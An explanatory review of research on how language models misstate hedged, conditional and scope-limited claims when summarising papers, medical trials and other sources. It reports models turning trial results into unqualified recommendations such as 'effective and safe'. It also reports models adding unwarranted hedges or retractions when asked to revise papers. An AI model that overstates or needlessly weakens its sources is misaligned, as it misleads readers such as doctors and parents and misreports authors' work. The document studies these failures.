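# How language models misstate hedged, conditional and qualified claims from their sources

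## Qualified claims and what counts as misstating them

A qualified claim is a statement that includes a limit on how certain it is or when it applies. For example, a treatment may help, a payment is due if the applicant has lived in the country for two years, or a result holds for one group of patients. Such claims are common in package leaflets, benefit rules, court judgments and research papers, and language models often drop the limit when they restate them. Researchers have studied this error under several names, including overgeneralisation, certainty distortion and unfaithful summarisation, and they do not always define it the same way.

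The error can arise whenever a model restates part of a text it has been given. In summarisation, the model shortens a document, so it has to leave things out, which can include qualifications. In document question answering, the model uses a document to answer a user's question, such as whether an insurance policy covers a burst pipe. If it answers only yes or no, it leaves out any conditions the policy places on that cover.

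In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question and gives them to the model, which writes its answer from them. The search can leave out a limit on a claim before the model writes anything. For example, it may return a passage that states a rule but miss the sentence, one paragraph earlier, that restricts the rule to tenants.

### Four kinds of qualification

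A hedge is wording that lowers the certainty of a claim, as in "The new valve may reduce leaks." A condition must hold for the claim to apply, as in "Customers get a refund if they cancel within a week." A scope restriction limits the people, things, times, places or amounts the claim covers, as in "The vaccine protected adults under 60." An attribution identifies who made the claim, as in "According to the manufacturer, the battery lasts ten hours."

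One sentence can contain all four kinds of qualification. "According to the ministry, most farms in the north may receive aid if they lost livestock" becomes "Farms receive aid" when they are all removed. The kinds can overlap. An attribution also tells readers how far to trust a claim, and Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, count phrases such as "according to" as markers of certainty, alongside "may" and verbs like "suggest".

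Linguists drew these distinctions before chatbots were used to summarise text. BioScope, a 2008 collection of biomedical texts, marks each word that signals negation or uncertainty and the part of the sentence that the word governs. In the CoNLL-2010 shared task, a public competition, language-processing programs had to find uncertain sentences and then identify which part of each was uncertain. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) traces this line of work. Identifying the uncertain part is important for summaries because a summariser can keep a hedge but attach it to the wrong claim. In "the drug lowers blood pressure and may prevent strokes", for example, "may" applies only to preventing strokes. FactBank, which Roser Saurí and James Pustejovsky published in 2009, covers events in news reports. Its annotators recorded how certain each event was and according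 to whom, so a reported denial can have one judgement for the person denying and another for the reporter.

### A trial conclusion and a model's version of it

A one-sentence summary can lose many of a finding's qualifications. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025), an experiment on 4,900 model-written summaries, compares the conclusion of a diabetes trial with a model's version of it. The trial tested dulaglutide, a once-weekly injection, on 154 people aged 10 to 17. Its investigators concluded that 0.75 or 1.5 mg a week controlled blood sugar better than placebo through 26 weeks in youths with type 2 diabetes, whether or not they were taking metformin or basal insulin. They added that the drug had no effect on body-mass index (BMI). Llama 3.3 70B, a model Meta released in 2024, turned this into a sentence recommending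 dulaglutide as "an effective and safe treatment option" for blood-sugar control in youths with type 2 diabetes.

| Part of the trial's conclusion | What it limits | In the model's sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 or 1.5 mg, once a week | how much | absent |
| through 26 weeks | how long | absent |
| youths with type 2 diabetes | whom | kept |
| with or without metformin or basal insulin | whom, by background treatment | absent |
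| superior to placebo | compared with what | "effective", with no comparison |
| no effect on BMI | which outcomes | absent |
| past tense ("was superior") | when | present tense ("is") |
| no statement on safety | | "safe" added |

All the limits here restrict scope. The investigators state their result without hedges or conditions, and only one of their limits is kept in full.

Some of these omissions matter more than others. The phrase about metformin and insulin hardly narrows the claim, since it covers patients with and without those drugs and excludes only young people on other diabetes medicines. Omitting the comparison with placebo is more serious, because a doctor choosing between dulaglutide and another drug learns from this trial only that dulaglutide works better than an inactive injection. "Effective" also covers a wide range of results. *Glucagon-like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists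 for the Treatment of Type 2 Diabetes*, a review of this class of drugs in young people, reports that 51% of those on dulaglutide brought their long-term blood-sugar measure below 7%, against 14% on placebo, so about half of the treated patients did not reach that level.

The added word "safe" has some basis in the trial's safety data, but without a qualifier it is a stronger claim than those data support. The same review reports adverse events in 69% of participants on placebo, 75% on the lower dose and 73% on the higher. Stomach and bowel complaints were more common on the drug, though mostly mild and short-lived. But about 100 young people took dulaglutide in the first 26 weeks, and a harm that affects one patient in a hundred has about a one-in-three chance of not appearing at all in a group of that size.

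"Treatment option" is also close to a recommendation. Peters and Chin-Yee list a near-identical phrase, from another model's summary of a vascular surgery trial, as an example of a model turning a description into a recommendation.

They class the dulaglutide sentence as a generic, a general statement with no quantity in its subject. Generics leave open how many cases they cover, so "children like sweets" may mean some children, most of them or all. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025) give "statins reduce cardiovascular events" as a typical scientific example. They warn that such sentences prompt overgeneralisation, especially when different audiences read them differently.

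### Which omissions change the claim

Every summary leaves things out, so omission alone does not misstate a source. One test is whether the source logically entails the summary, meaning that the source cannot be true unless the summary is also true. "She won a medal in 1986" entails "she won a medal", so a summary can drop the date without misstating the claim.

"The compound may cause headaches" does not entail "the compound causes headaches". The hedged sentence would still have been reasonable if the compound turned out to be harmless. "Q if P" does not entail "Q" either. For example, a refund promised to those who cancel within a week is not promised to those who cancel after a month. "Most patients in the trial improved" does not entail "patients improve", which drops both "most" and the restriction to the trial. "The manufacturer says the battery lasts ten hours" does not entail "the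 battery lasts ten hours", because the manufacturer can say this of a battery that lasts six.

An omission is harmful when it makes a claim stronger or broader than the source supports, so that the shortened claim could be false even if the source is true. If the shortened claim follows from the source, the omission only loses detail.

*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives much the same rule as written instructions to a language model that judges claims extracted from longer texts. The model must pass a claim that has lost a date, a place or an instrument if the core assertion stays the same, so "Alice played for Team B in 2008" may become "Alice played for Team B". It must fail a claim that has lost "could" or "probably", "if" or "unless", a quantity such as "most", or an adjective that restricts the subject to a smaller group. Liu and colleagues also distinguish partial lists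 from complete ones. A claim may mention only the GPS from a sentence about a car that features GPS and anti-lock brakes, but it may not mention only the hydrogen from a sentence saying that a water molecule is composed of two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom, because "is composed of" implies that the list is complete.

Sorting words by type doesn't always show which ones can be dropped, as one of the instructions' own examples illustrates. In "Public universities in Germany offer tuition-free education", "public" is treated as the word that must stay, while "in Germany" is a place, which is on the list of things that may be dropped. Yet "public universities offer tuition-free education" is broader than the source and false in many countries. Only the proviso about the core of the assertion rules out this omission.

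Whether a modifier can be dropped without making a claim false depends on its position in the sentence. Logicians describe this with monotonicity, the property that determines whether replacing a term with a broader or narrower one preserves truth. Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues (2019) explain how it works in *HELP*, a dataset of about 36,000 sentence pairs for training programs to make such inferences. After "some", a broader term is safe. If some changes in personal values are part of growing older, then some changes in values are too. After "no" or "at most ten", only a narrower term is safe. "At most ten commissioners spend time at home" entails "at most ten female commissioners spend time at home", but not the reverse, so a summariser who deletes "female" from the second sentence makes a new, stronger claim. Negation has the same effect on dates. "Alice did not play for Team B in 2008"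 does not entail that Alice never played for Team B. A second reversal can cancel the first, as when "no" appears inside an "if" clause, and dropping the modifier is then safe again.

Generic claims, such as "universities are free" or "youths benefit from a drug", are closer in meaning to "most" than to "some". They apply to the group in general, and each deleted restriction enlarges that group.

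Suppose the model had written instead that dulaglutide was superior to placebo in a trial of youths with type 2 diabetes. That sentence would omit the dose, the 26 weeks and the background treatment, but it would still follow from the source because it reports what happened in the trial. The model's actual sentence is a general claim about what the drug *is*, with no dose or time limit. That claim could be false even if the trial's conclusion were correct, for example if the drug stopped working in the second year. Because the same omissions are harmful in a general claim but not in a report of an event, counting missing details would not distinguish the two.

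### Supported sentences that still mislead

Every sentence in a summary can pass the entailment test, and the summary can still leave its reader with a false belief. People assume that a writer has left out nothing important, and they draw conclusions, called implicatures, from what the writer chose to mention. *Decontextualization* (2021), a study of how to make a sentence understandable outside its document, gives the example of someone asking whether Croatia has ever won the football World Cup. The reply is that the team's best result was losing the 2018 final. Listeners infer that Croatia has never won, although the reply does not state it.

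*Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao, 2026) collects cases in which a valid inference produces a misleading sentence. The case most relevant to conditional claims is conditional perfection, in which people hear "if" as "only if". People told that tariffs will rise if interest rates do not fall conclude that tariffs will stay the same if rates do fall. Readers can make the same mistake with official rules. If a benefit is open to anyone over 66 and also to anyone with a disability, the rules entail an assistant's answer that "you qualify if you have a disability", but a 70-year-old without a disability who reads it may well not apply.

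The omitted BMI finding is one such case. The model's sentence is only about blood sugar, so leaving out "no effect on BMI" doesn't make it false. But many readers know this class of drugs for weight loss in adults. A parent who does could easily expect an overweight child to lose weight too, contrary to what the trial reported.

News headlines are a closer parallel to summaries, because they also stand in for a text that most people will not open. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *What's Left Unsaid?*, define a misleading omission by comparing the impression that a headline and picture give on their own with the impression that the full article gives. A preview is misleading if the difference substantially changes what the event seems to be or to imply. In their example, the preview suggests a coordinated crackdown on lawbreakers, while the article focuses on public worry about aggressive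 operations against ordinary immigrants. The definition works, at least for clear cases. Li and colleagues had two language models label the previews, kept only those on which the two agreed, and found that human annotators matched the labels more than 94% of the time. Discarding the disputed previews must have raised that figure.

Outright invention may not be the usual way of misleading. *RCMN* (2026), an analysis of influential public messages, found that most misleading cases involved unsupported inference, exaggeration, omission, lost context or misattribution. Those messages were not model summaries, so the finding doesn't show how often models mislead in these ways.

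Whether a claim is misleading is harder to settle than whether the evidence entails it, because the answer depends on what readers infer. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, places soundness in semantics, the study of what sentences mean, and misleadingness in pragmatics, the study of what people convey by using them. Chan and colleagues considered requiring a claim to be logically sound and also pass some further check, but rejected this because it would rule out sensible inferences that strict logic does not license. For example, from "it is possible that the Fed will raise rates" people infer that it is possible the Fed will not. They propose instead that a language model list the conclusions readers are likely to draw from a claim, so that a program can test each one against the evidence. They concede that the model may list conclusions no reader would draw.

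In practice, the first check for a misstated qualification is whether the source entails the summary. This catches a dropped "may", "if" or "most" without any assumptions about how readers will interpret the summary. If the summary passes, someone still has to judge what readers are likely to infer from it, and people will disagree about that more often.

### Faithfulness, factuality, certainty and calibration

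Researchers judge model outputs on faithfulness, which is agreement with the source whether or not the source is right, and on factuality, which is agreement with the world. A sentence can meet one standard and fail the other. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) makes this distinction and treats faithfulness as the standard for summarisation, document question answering and retrieval-augmented generation.

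If larger and longer trials show that dulaglutide is effective and safe in young people, Llama's sentence will be factual but still unfaithful to this trial. Peters and Chin-Yee judge summaries against the source and don't assess whether the evidence justified the scientists' own conclusions. This makes measurement possible because a judge needs only the two texts. It also means that a summary counts as correct if it repeats, word for word, an abstract that overstates its findings.

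*Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* (2026) describes a 2020 study by Maynez and colleagues as the first large-scale work on faithfulness in model summaries. They found unsupported content in over 30% of the summaries that models of the day produced. They also found that ROUGE, a standard score based on word overlap with a reference text, did not track faithfulness. ROUGE would miss a lost qualification because a summary that drops a single "may" shares nearly all its words with one that keeps it. Researchers in this tradition divide errors into those that contradict the source and those that add to it. A dropped hedge fits neither category comfortably, because "causes" does not contradict "may cause" and introduces no new drug or disease.

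Expressed certainty is how sure a text sounds. Belem and colleagues distinguish it from factuality and give an example from radiology. A radiologist reported extra empty space behind a patient's breastbone and offered chronic obstructive pulmonary disease as one possible explanation among others. Qwen3 8B, a small open model, paraphrased the report and attributed the space to that disease. The paraphrase was factual if the patient had the disease, but the radiologist had left the diagnosis open, and a clinician who read only the paraphrase could start treatment too early.

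Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. This can't be judged from a single sentence, because it takes many answers and a record of which were right. A perfectly calibrated model can still misreport a hedge, because the doubt in "may cause" is the source author's, not the model's. The literature uses the term loosely. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) contains a checklist for judging summaries in which six questions about faithfulness to the source appear under the heading "Certainty Calibration". The questions cover whether the summary drops hedges, turns a preliminary finding into an established fact, or credits one study's claim to a broader consensus.

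### Qualifications that the source lacks

The entailment test detects claims that are stronger than the source but misses claims that are weaker. "Dulaglutide was superior to placebo" entails "dulaglutide may have been superior to placebo", so the weaker sentence passes even though it misreports a trial with a clear result. This is harmful because, as Chan and colleagues explain, a reader who sees "it is possible that" concludes that the writer does not know. A faithful summary must therefore be neither stronger nor weaker than its source. Peters and Chin-Yee also recorded summaries that narrowed a claim's scope, which they call undergeneralisation, and found this far rarer than overgeneralisation in their tests.

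Recent models readily add qualifications in a different task, revising text. Liao and colleagues took 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers that predate ChatGPT and asked twelve models to revise each one so that it would hold up under peer review. Another model then compared each revision with its original. It counted qualifications that had no basis in the original paragraph, such as a remark that some gain does not by itself establish a conclusion, and tracked what happened to each original claim.

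| Writer | Unsupported qualifications per 100 words, in paragraphs analysing results | Claims softened | Claims retracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original authors | 0.04 | | |
| GPT-4o | 0.04 | 15% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.47 | 28% | 0.6% |
| GPT-6-astra | 1.30 | 38% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.08 | 12% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.04 | 8% | 0.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.18 | 17% | 1.0% |

Whether models added unsupported qualifications depended mostly on what they were asked to do. When Liao and colleagues asked only for polishing, no model, including GPT-6-astra, added unsupported qualifications beyond the level of the originals. When the request was for scientific accuracy, with no mention of reviewers, most of the added qualifications returned.

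An addition that the paragraph does not support can still be right, because the rest of the paper, which the model did not see, may support it. Two doctoral students therefore read the full papers and judged a sample of the changes, taken from revisions where the prompt had told the models to address a reviewer's likely concerns. Both students classed 18 of GPT-6-astra's changes as retractions, and they agreed that 13 of these were warranted and one was unnecessary. They agreed that only 16 of the 60 added qualifications were warranted, while 3 were wrong and 36 were redundant, often because the authors had already hedged or limited the claim.

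## Experiments comparing the scope of conclusions in papers and in model summaries

The dulaglutide sentence came from the main experiment on whether models broaden scientific findings. Peters and Chin-Yee asked ten models to summarize abstracts and full articles from leading journals, then checked whether each summary's conclusions applied more widely than those of the original.

The researchers used 200 abstracts, half from four general medical journals (the *Lancet*, the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *JAMA* and the *BMJ*) and half from multidisciplinary journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. They also used 100 full articles on clinical studies from the same medical journals. The ten models wrote 4,300 summaries of abstracts and 600 of articles. Four of the models were in wide use in January 2024: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA 2 70B and Claude 2. The other six, which the researchers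 tested in March 2025, were ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, LLaMA 3.3 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek.

### Three ways to broaden a conclusion

Two researchers searched each text's statements of results for three kinds of broad claim. One is the generic, a general statement that doesn't specify which people or how many it covers. For example, a trial found that, among patients having a hip or knee replaced for osteoarthritis, those on aspirin had more blood clots within 90 days than those on enoxaparin, another drug that prevents clots. LLaMA 3.3 wrote that enoxaparin "is more effective than aspirin" at preventing clots after these operations, which omits the 90-day limit and extends the claim beyond the trial's patients.

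Changing a finding from past to present tense also counts as broadening it, because the present tense implies that a result from one sample applies to other people and still holds. One abstract stated that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more of one kind of early heartbeat than avoiding caffeine. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" these heartbeats.

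The last kind turns a description into a recommendation. The abstract of a study on official messages mentioned "immediate implications for government communicators", and Claude 2 wrote that government communicators "should consider" more formal designs. The line between description and recommendation is harder to draw than the other two, because an abstract can itself come close to recommending something. In another of the paper's examples, an abstract described its results as "supporting the use of the Mediterranean diet" in heart patients, and Claude 3.5 wrote that the diet "should be considered".

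A text with at least one such claim counted as generalised, and any other text as restricted. To check the coding, a third researcher coded 100 of the texts without knowing which came from models. Agreement was high, with kappa values between 0.79 and 0.95 (kappa is 1 when coders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance).

### The counts, model by model

Peters and Chin-Yee report two counts for the 100 medical abstracts and ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them. The first count found a generalised conclusion in 20 of the abstracts and 65 of the summaries, a net increase of 45. The second compared each abstract with its own summary and found that ChatGPT-4o had broadened 48 restricted conclusions and narrowed 3 generalised ones, which gives the same net increase. Only the 80 abstracts with restricted conclusions could become broader on this measure, and ChatGPT-4o broadened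 60% of them.

The table gives the number of generalised summaries for the same 100 medical abstracts, with models ordered by their results on a plain request for a summary. The other two columns are for prompts that asked the model to work step by step or to avoid inaccuracies. Blank cells are combinations the researchers did not test.

| Model | Plain request | Step by step | Avoid inaccuracies |
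|---|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | | |
| Claude 2 | 19 | | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | | |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | | |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | | |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |

On the plain request, LLaMA 3.3 broadened 71 of the 80 restricted abstracts. Claude 3.5 broadened 14.

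Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that six of the ten models generalised significantly more than the abstracts did, and that no Claude model was among them. But Claude 3.7 differed little from ChatGPT-4.5, which was one of the six. Claude 3.7 produced 40 generalised summaries, twice the number in the originals, and ChatGPT-4.5 produced 41. ChatGPT-4.5's p-value of 0.047 also missed the stricter threshold of 0.025 that Peters and Chin-Yee had set to allow for multiple tests. The number of generalised summaries rose with each Claude version, from 19 to 31 to 40.

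The evidence that newer models did worse is strongest for LLaMA. The researchers ran both versions in the same way on the same abstracts, and the count rose from 51 to 89. OpenAI's models did not get steadily worse. ChatGPT-4.5 generalised much less often than both ChatGPT-4o and the older GPT-4 Turbo, though the researchers note that it was still a research preview. When given a plain request, DeepSeek also generalised slightly less often than GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA 2.

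The paper's ratios are larger than the ratios between these counts because they compare odds. LLaMA 3.3's summaries are described there as 39 times more likely than the abstracts to contain a generalised conclusion, but LLaMA had only about four and a half times as many generalised texts. The odds of a generalised text were 89 to 11 for LLaMA and 20 to 80 for the abstracts, a ratio of about 32 before the statistical model's adjustments.

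Almost all of the evidence comes from medicine. Of the 200 abstracts, 108 had generalised conclusions: 20 of the 100 medical abstracts and 88 of the 100 from multidisciplinary journals. Summaries could therefore broaden the conclusions of only 12 multidisciplinary abstracts. For the four older models, subtracting the medical summaries from the totals leaves between 83 and 91 generalised summaries of the multidisciplinary abstracts per model, about the same as in the originals. The six newer models summarised only medical abstracts. The experiment therefore shows what models do with cautiously worded medical conclusions, but provides little evidence about fields where papers already state their conclusions as generics.

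### Asking for accuracy, and lowering the temperature

When Peters and Chin-Yee told models not to introduce any inaccuracies, the odds of a generalised conclusion nearly doubled (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). The effect varied greatly between models. The number of generalised summaries rose from 46 to 87 for DeepSeek and from 50 to 56 for GPT-4 Turbo, but fell from 31 to 24 for Claude 3.5.

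The paper suggests a parallel with people who think of a pink elephant when told not to, but presents this as an untested guess. It also tested only one wording, so the result could be due to that particular sentence and not to requests for accuracy in general. In Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*, Max Rollwage of Limbic, a company that makes AI for mental health care, similarly commented that a deeper analysis of prompts might have improved or clarified the results. The step-by-step prompt, which told models to "take a deep breath", had no significant overall effect, though it raised DeepSeek's count by 22 and lowered LLaMA 3.3's by 13.

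Temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each word, made a larger difference. At 0, the model nearly always chooses the most probable word. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower in the 400 summaries collected at 0 than in those collected at 0.7, although an experiment on expressed certainty conflicts with this result. Many chat interfaces do not let users change the temperature.

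### Comparison with summaries by medical experts

People also broaden findings when they summarise them, so Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries of the 100 full medical articles with those in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where experts summarise new research for doctors. The models' summaries were significantly more general than the articles, while the experts' were not. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in a model's summary as in an expert's (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

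The figure of 4.85 is again an odds ratio. If 30% of the experts' summaries had contained a generalised conclusion, it would mean that about 68% of the models' summaries did, a little over twice the experts' share. Press coverage reported the figure as "five times more likely", and Live Science also applied it to Llama, which was not part of the comparison.

The comparison did not include Claude, which would probably have lowered the pooled ratio. The 600 summaries came from GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 400 of them, 100 through its API and 300 in three runs of ChatGPT-4. The ratio varied widely, from about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo through the API to 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek.

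The choice of human writers matters too. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that experts writing for other experts are not typical, and that university press offices, which have reasons to promote their research, might generalise more. The comparison therefore shows that skilled people can summarise these articles without broadening their conclusions, which is a useful standard for a model, but not that the average press release would make narrower claims than a model.

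### Whether a broader conclusion is an error

In the online essay *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch accepts that the summaries went beyond the wording of the abstracts but questions whether this makes them wrong, since the researchers judged them only against the source. A drug that worked in a well-run trial may well work in similar patients elsewhere, and a summary that includes this claim could be scientifically sound.

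Peters and Chin-Yee agree that some generalisation is warranted and that readers often want to know what a result means for them. But they argue that a user who asks only for a summary should get the original's conclusions, so any change in scope is a fault. That is a reasonable test of faithfulness, but Utrecht University's press release, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, went further and reported "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. The 73% figure measures how often summaries broadened the original's conclusions, not how often they were inaccurate, and it comes from one model, LLaMA 3.3, given the prompt that increased overgeneralisation.

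Grawitch also argues that the comparison mixes genres, because abstracts in elite journals are unusually guarded, while readers expect a summary to include some interpretation, as a paper's discussion section does. The *Journal Watch* results partly answer this objection. Those summaries also had to make each study useful to a busy doctor, yet they stayed close to the scope of the articles. Models given the whole article, including the discussion, still generalised more than the article did.

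His objection is stronger for verb tense. Medical journals tend to report results in the past tense, and someone who retells a finding in ordinary English may switch to the present without meaning to claim more. The results depend heavily on tense. Generics are in the present tense by definition, and recommendations almost always are, so a text with any of the three kinds of broad claim will nearly always contain a present-tense one. Peters and Chin-Yee break down the results for the four older models by type of shift. In all eight combinations of model and prompt, the number of texts that became generalised equals the number that moved from past to present, so coding only tense would have produced the same totals.

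In their study of generics, Peters and colleagues tested whether the tense of a research conclusion changes how widely readers think it applies. They had 432 people and two chatbots rate the scope of 18 conclusions on a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people". Each conclusion had a generic, a past-tense and a hedged version. Ratings for the past-tense versions were about a third of a point lower on average than for the generic ones. This effect is modest, and it was larger among psychologists and biomedical researchers than among laypeople. An earlier study of laypeople by Clelland and Haigh found no such difference.

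The same experiment raises a problem for the 2025 coding. Peters and colleagues classed "the study suggests that statins reduce the risk" as a hedged claim, and respondents rated the hedged versions (a mixture of "suggests" and "might") as almost as narrow as the past-tense ones. In 2025, Peters and Chin-Yee counted such sentences as overgeneralisations. Seven of the nine examples they print attribute the claim to the study or its findings, and four of those, including LLaMA's sentence about enoxaparin, use the word "suggest". They respond that a hedged claim can still be broader than the original paper's conclusion, and for some wordings this is clearly right. "The study concluded that surgery is associated with less cancer" misreports a study that drew a narrower conclusion. "The study suggests" is a milder fault, but the headline figures count it the same as a bare generic.

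Each text is coded as either generalised or restricted, so one present-tense sentence makes a summary generalised even if the sentence before it gives the result with its dose, duration and patients. Longer summaries have more chances to contain such a sentence, and the statistical models do not control for length. The coding can also miss lost hedges, because a summary that changed "may have reduced" to "reduced" could still count as restricted. The percentages are therefore a poor estimate of how often a reader would be misled. They are more dependable for comparing models given the same abstracts and prompts, because most of these weaknesses affect every model.

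### Evidence on later models

The finding that newer models did worse only covers the period up to March 2025, and the later evidence comes from different tests. The closest to a repeat is a small test by Grawitch, who ran the three prompts on the Peters and Chin-Yee paper itself, using ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The broad claims did not reliably appear. He calls this result anecdotal, and the test used only one paper, which is an odd choice because it is full of warnings against overgeneralising.

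Peters and colleagues asked people and chatbots how best to report a statistically significant finding with a medium-sized effect. ChatGPT-5 chose the unqualified generic ("XYZ is an effective treatment") 52% of the time, compared with 6% for the human respondents. DeepSeek-V3.1 was closer to the humans and most often chose "this study suggests". The survey measured preferences rather than behaviour in summaries, but ChatGPT-5's answers give no sign that the tendency to overgeneralise had gone.

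*Faithful by Design* (2026) evaluated clinical-trial summaries that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote for different audiences. The three models had broadly similar strengths and weaknesses across six measures of quality. Their worst failing was that they regularly added claims with no basis in the trial record. The study did not measure scope separately, so broadened conclusions could be only some of these unsupported claims.

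The best evidence on recent systems comes from *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026), which examined models on a harder task, writing long reports after searching the web. It calls a conclusion smoothed if its sources support part of it but the whole is stronger or broader than the evidence allows. One program extracts a report's main conclusions, a second searches the cited documents for support, and a third searches them for limits and contrary findings. A model then scores each conclusion from 1 (a good match with the evidence) to 5, and a score of 3 or more means the conclusion is materially overstated.

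In one example, which the scoring program gave a 4, a report stated that a family of AI models needs substantially fewer parameters than its rivals and is less prone to overfitting (learning quirks of the training data that do not hold elsewhere). The cited documents showed these advantages only in particular comparisons. In others, the models were as large as their rivals or larger, and they could overfit more when trained on little data.

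On ResearcherBench, one of four sets of research questions, the program gave a score of 3 or more to 27% of conclusions from GPT-5.6 Sol, 29% from GPT-5.6 Luna, just over half from Claude Opus 5.5, nearly 60% from Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% from Gemini Deep Research. These shares may be too high, because one of the human annotators scored a sample and agreed with only 62% of the program's scores of 3 or more. The order of the systems is probably more reliable than the percentages, as the gaps were similar on the other three sets.

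This order reverses the one from 2025, when Claude generalised least. Both results can be right, because combining many sources is a different task from summarising one abstract. Peters and Chin-Yee advised people to use Claude, or to consider older models, for summaries of science, but their evidence concerns models that have since had several successors, and it doesn't extend to research reports.

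Their warning about accuracy prompts also did not hold in the study by Singha Roy and colleagues. Telling Sonnet 5 to match its claims to the evidence reduced its share of overstated conclusions from 61% to 44%, while Luna's fell only from 29% to 26%. When the models were also given the full text of the cited documents, the shares were 25% for Sonnet 5 and 12% for Luna. The instructions had more effect when the models had the full documents, which they often did not. By default, Sonnet 5 opened 2% of the pages it cited. Luna opened 19% and otherwise worked from search extracts, typically under 600 characters long.

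### Abstracts that claim more than their papers

A model given only a paper's abstract can repeat it faithfully and still overstate the paper, if the abstract is worded more boldly than the rest. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) examines such differences in articles from eight journals published by MDPI. Thelwall gave each full article to GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, and asked it to name the main result and rate, from 1 to 10, how strongly the authors claimed it in the abstract, in the discussion and in the conclusions. He obtained all three ratings for about 14,000 articles.

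In six of the eight journals, including those on healthcare, electronics and agronomy, the weakest claim was in the discussion and the strongest was in either the abstract or the conclusions. In the humanities and social sciences journals, the strength of claims differed little between sections.

GPT-OSS 120B was the only judge. Thelwall considered a check against human readers unnecessary because he wanted to know how a model would interpret the text. That is a fair reason to use a model, but another model might rate the sections differently. He also had to leave out more than half of the articles in most journals, often because they lacked a separate discussion or conclusion. The model was given the whole article when it rated the abstract, so the experiment did not reproduce the situation in the paper's title, where a model has only the abstract. No model wrote a summary, so the ratings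 show only that abstracts in these journals often sound more certain than discussions, which could make a model that relies on abstracts overconfident.

Thelwall's results also bear on the dispute over the 2025 experiment. Grawitch holds that abstracts are the most cautious part of a paper and that discussions go further, so a model that goes beyond the abstract may only be matching the discussion. In most of Thelwall's journals, however, the discussion stated the main result less strongly than the abstract did. This finding concerns the strength of claims in MDPI journals, so it may not apply to their scope or to journals like the *Lancet*. But if the same holds in medicine, a summary that is broader than the abstract is even further from the discussion, and Peters and Chin-Yee chose a lenient standard.

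## Experiments on how rewriting changes the certainty a text expresses

Peters and Chin-Yee's coding for scope can miss a lost hedge. Belem and colleagues measured changes in certainty directly by having five language models rewrite scientific findings and radiology sentences, then checking whether each rewrite sounded more or less certain than its source. Certainty shifted in 12.5% to 75.3% of rewrites, depending on the model and the task.

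### Measuring a change in certainty

Let c be the certainty a text expresses, on a scale from 0 to 1. The change that a rewrite makes is

δ = c(rewrite) − c(source)

δ is positive when the rewrite sounds more certain than its source and negative when it sounds less certain. Belem and colleagues define certainty distortion as the share of rewrites for which δ is not zero, and split it into inflation (upward shifts) and deflation (downward shifts). Shifts in opposite directions don't cancel out, so a model that inflates 20% of claims and deflates another 20% has a distortion rate of 40%.

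In practice the researchers never calculate c. They tried programs that score one text at a time, but the scores clustered near the top of the scale. One program gave 0.997 to a sentence in which findings "suggested the importance" of the liver in a disease, and 0.999 to a version with "strongly support" instead.

They therefore had a model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, compare the two texts side by side. The prompt labelled them Text A and Text B and didn't reveal which was the original. The model reasoned about the signs of certainty in each text, then chose one of five answers, from "Clearly A" through "No Clear Difference" to "Clearly B". Because model judges can favour a text for its position, they ran each pair in both orders. If both answers favoured the same text but differed in strength, they used the milder one. If the answers favoured different texts, they counted the pair as a tie.

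Such conflicts affected 7% to 13% of the science paraphrases, depending on the model that wrote them, and 10% to 18% of the news-style rewrites. A stronger model, GPT-5.1, reviewed the conflicting pairs and mostly either called them ties or contradicted itself in the same way.

### How well the judge matches human readers

Belem and colleagues first tested the judge on scientific findings that other models had edited to sound more certain, less certain or equally certain. It recognised 99 of 100 findings with lowered certainty and 91 of 100 with raised certainty. But it also reported a shift in 13 of the 100 pairs meant to match, nine upward and four downward. Some of those pairs may really have differed, since three of the researchers agreed poorly when they labelled such pairs themselves. The test also used an earlier version of the judge's instructions, with three possible answers instead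 of five. Even so, the lowest rate of reported shifts among the five models' single-sentence rewrites was 12.5%, which is about what the judge might report if nothing had changed.

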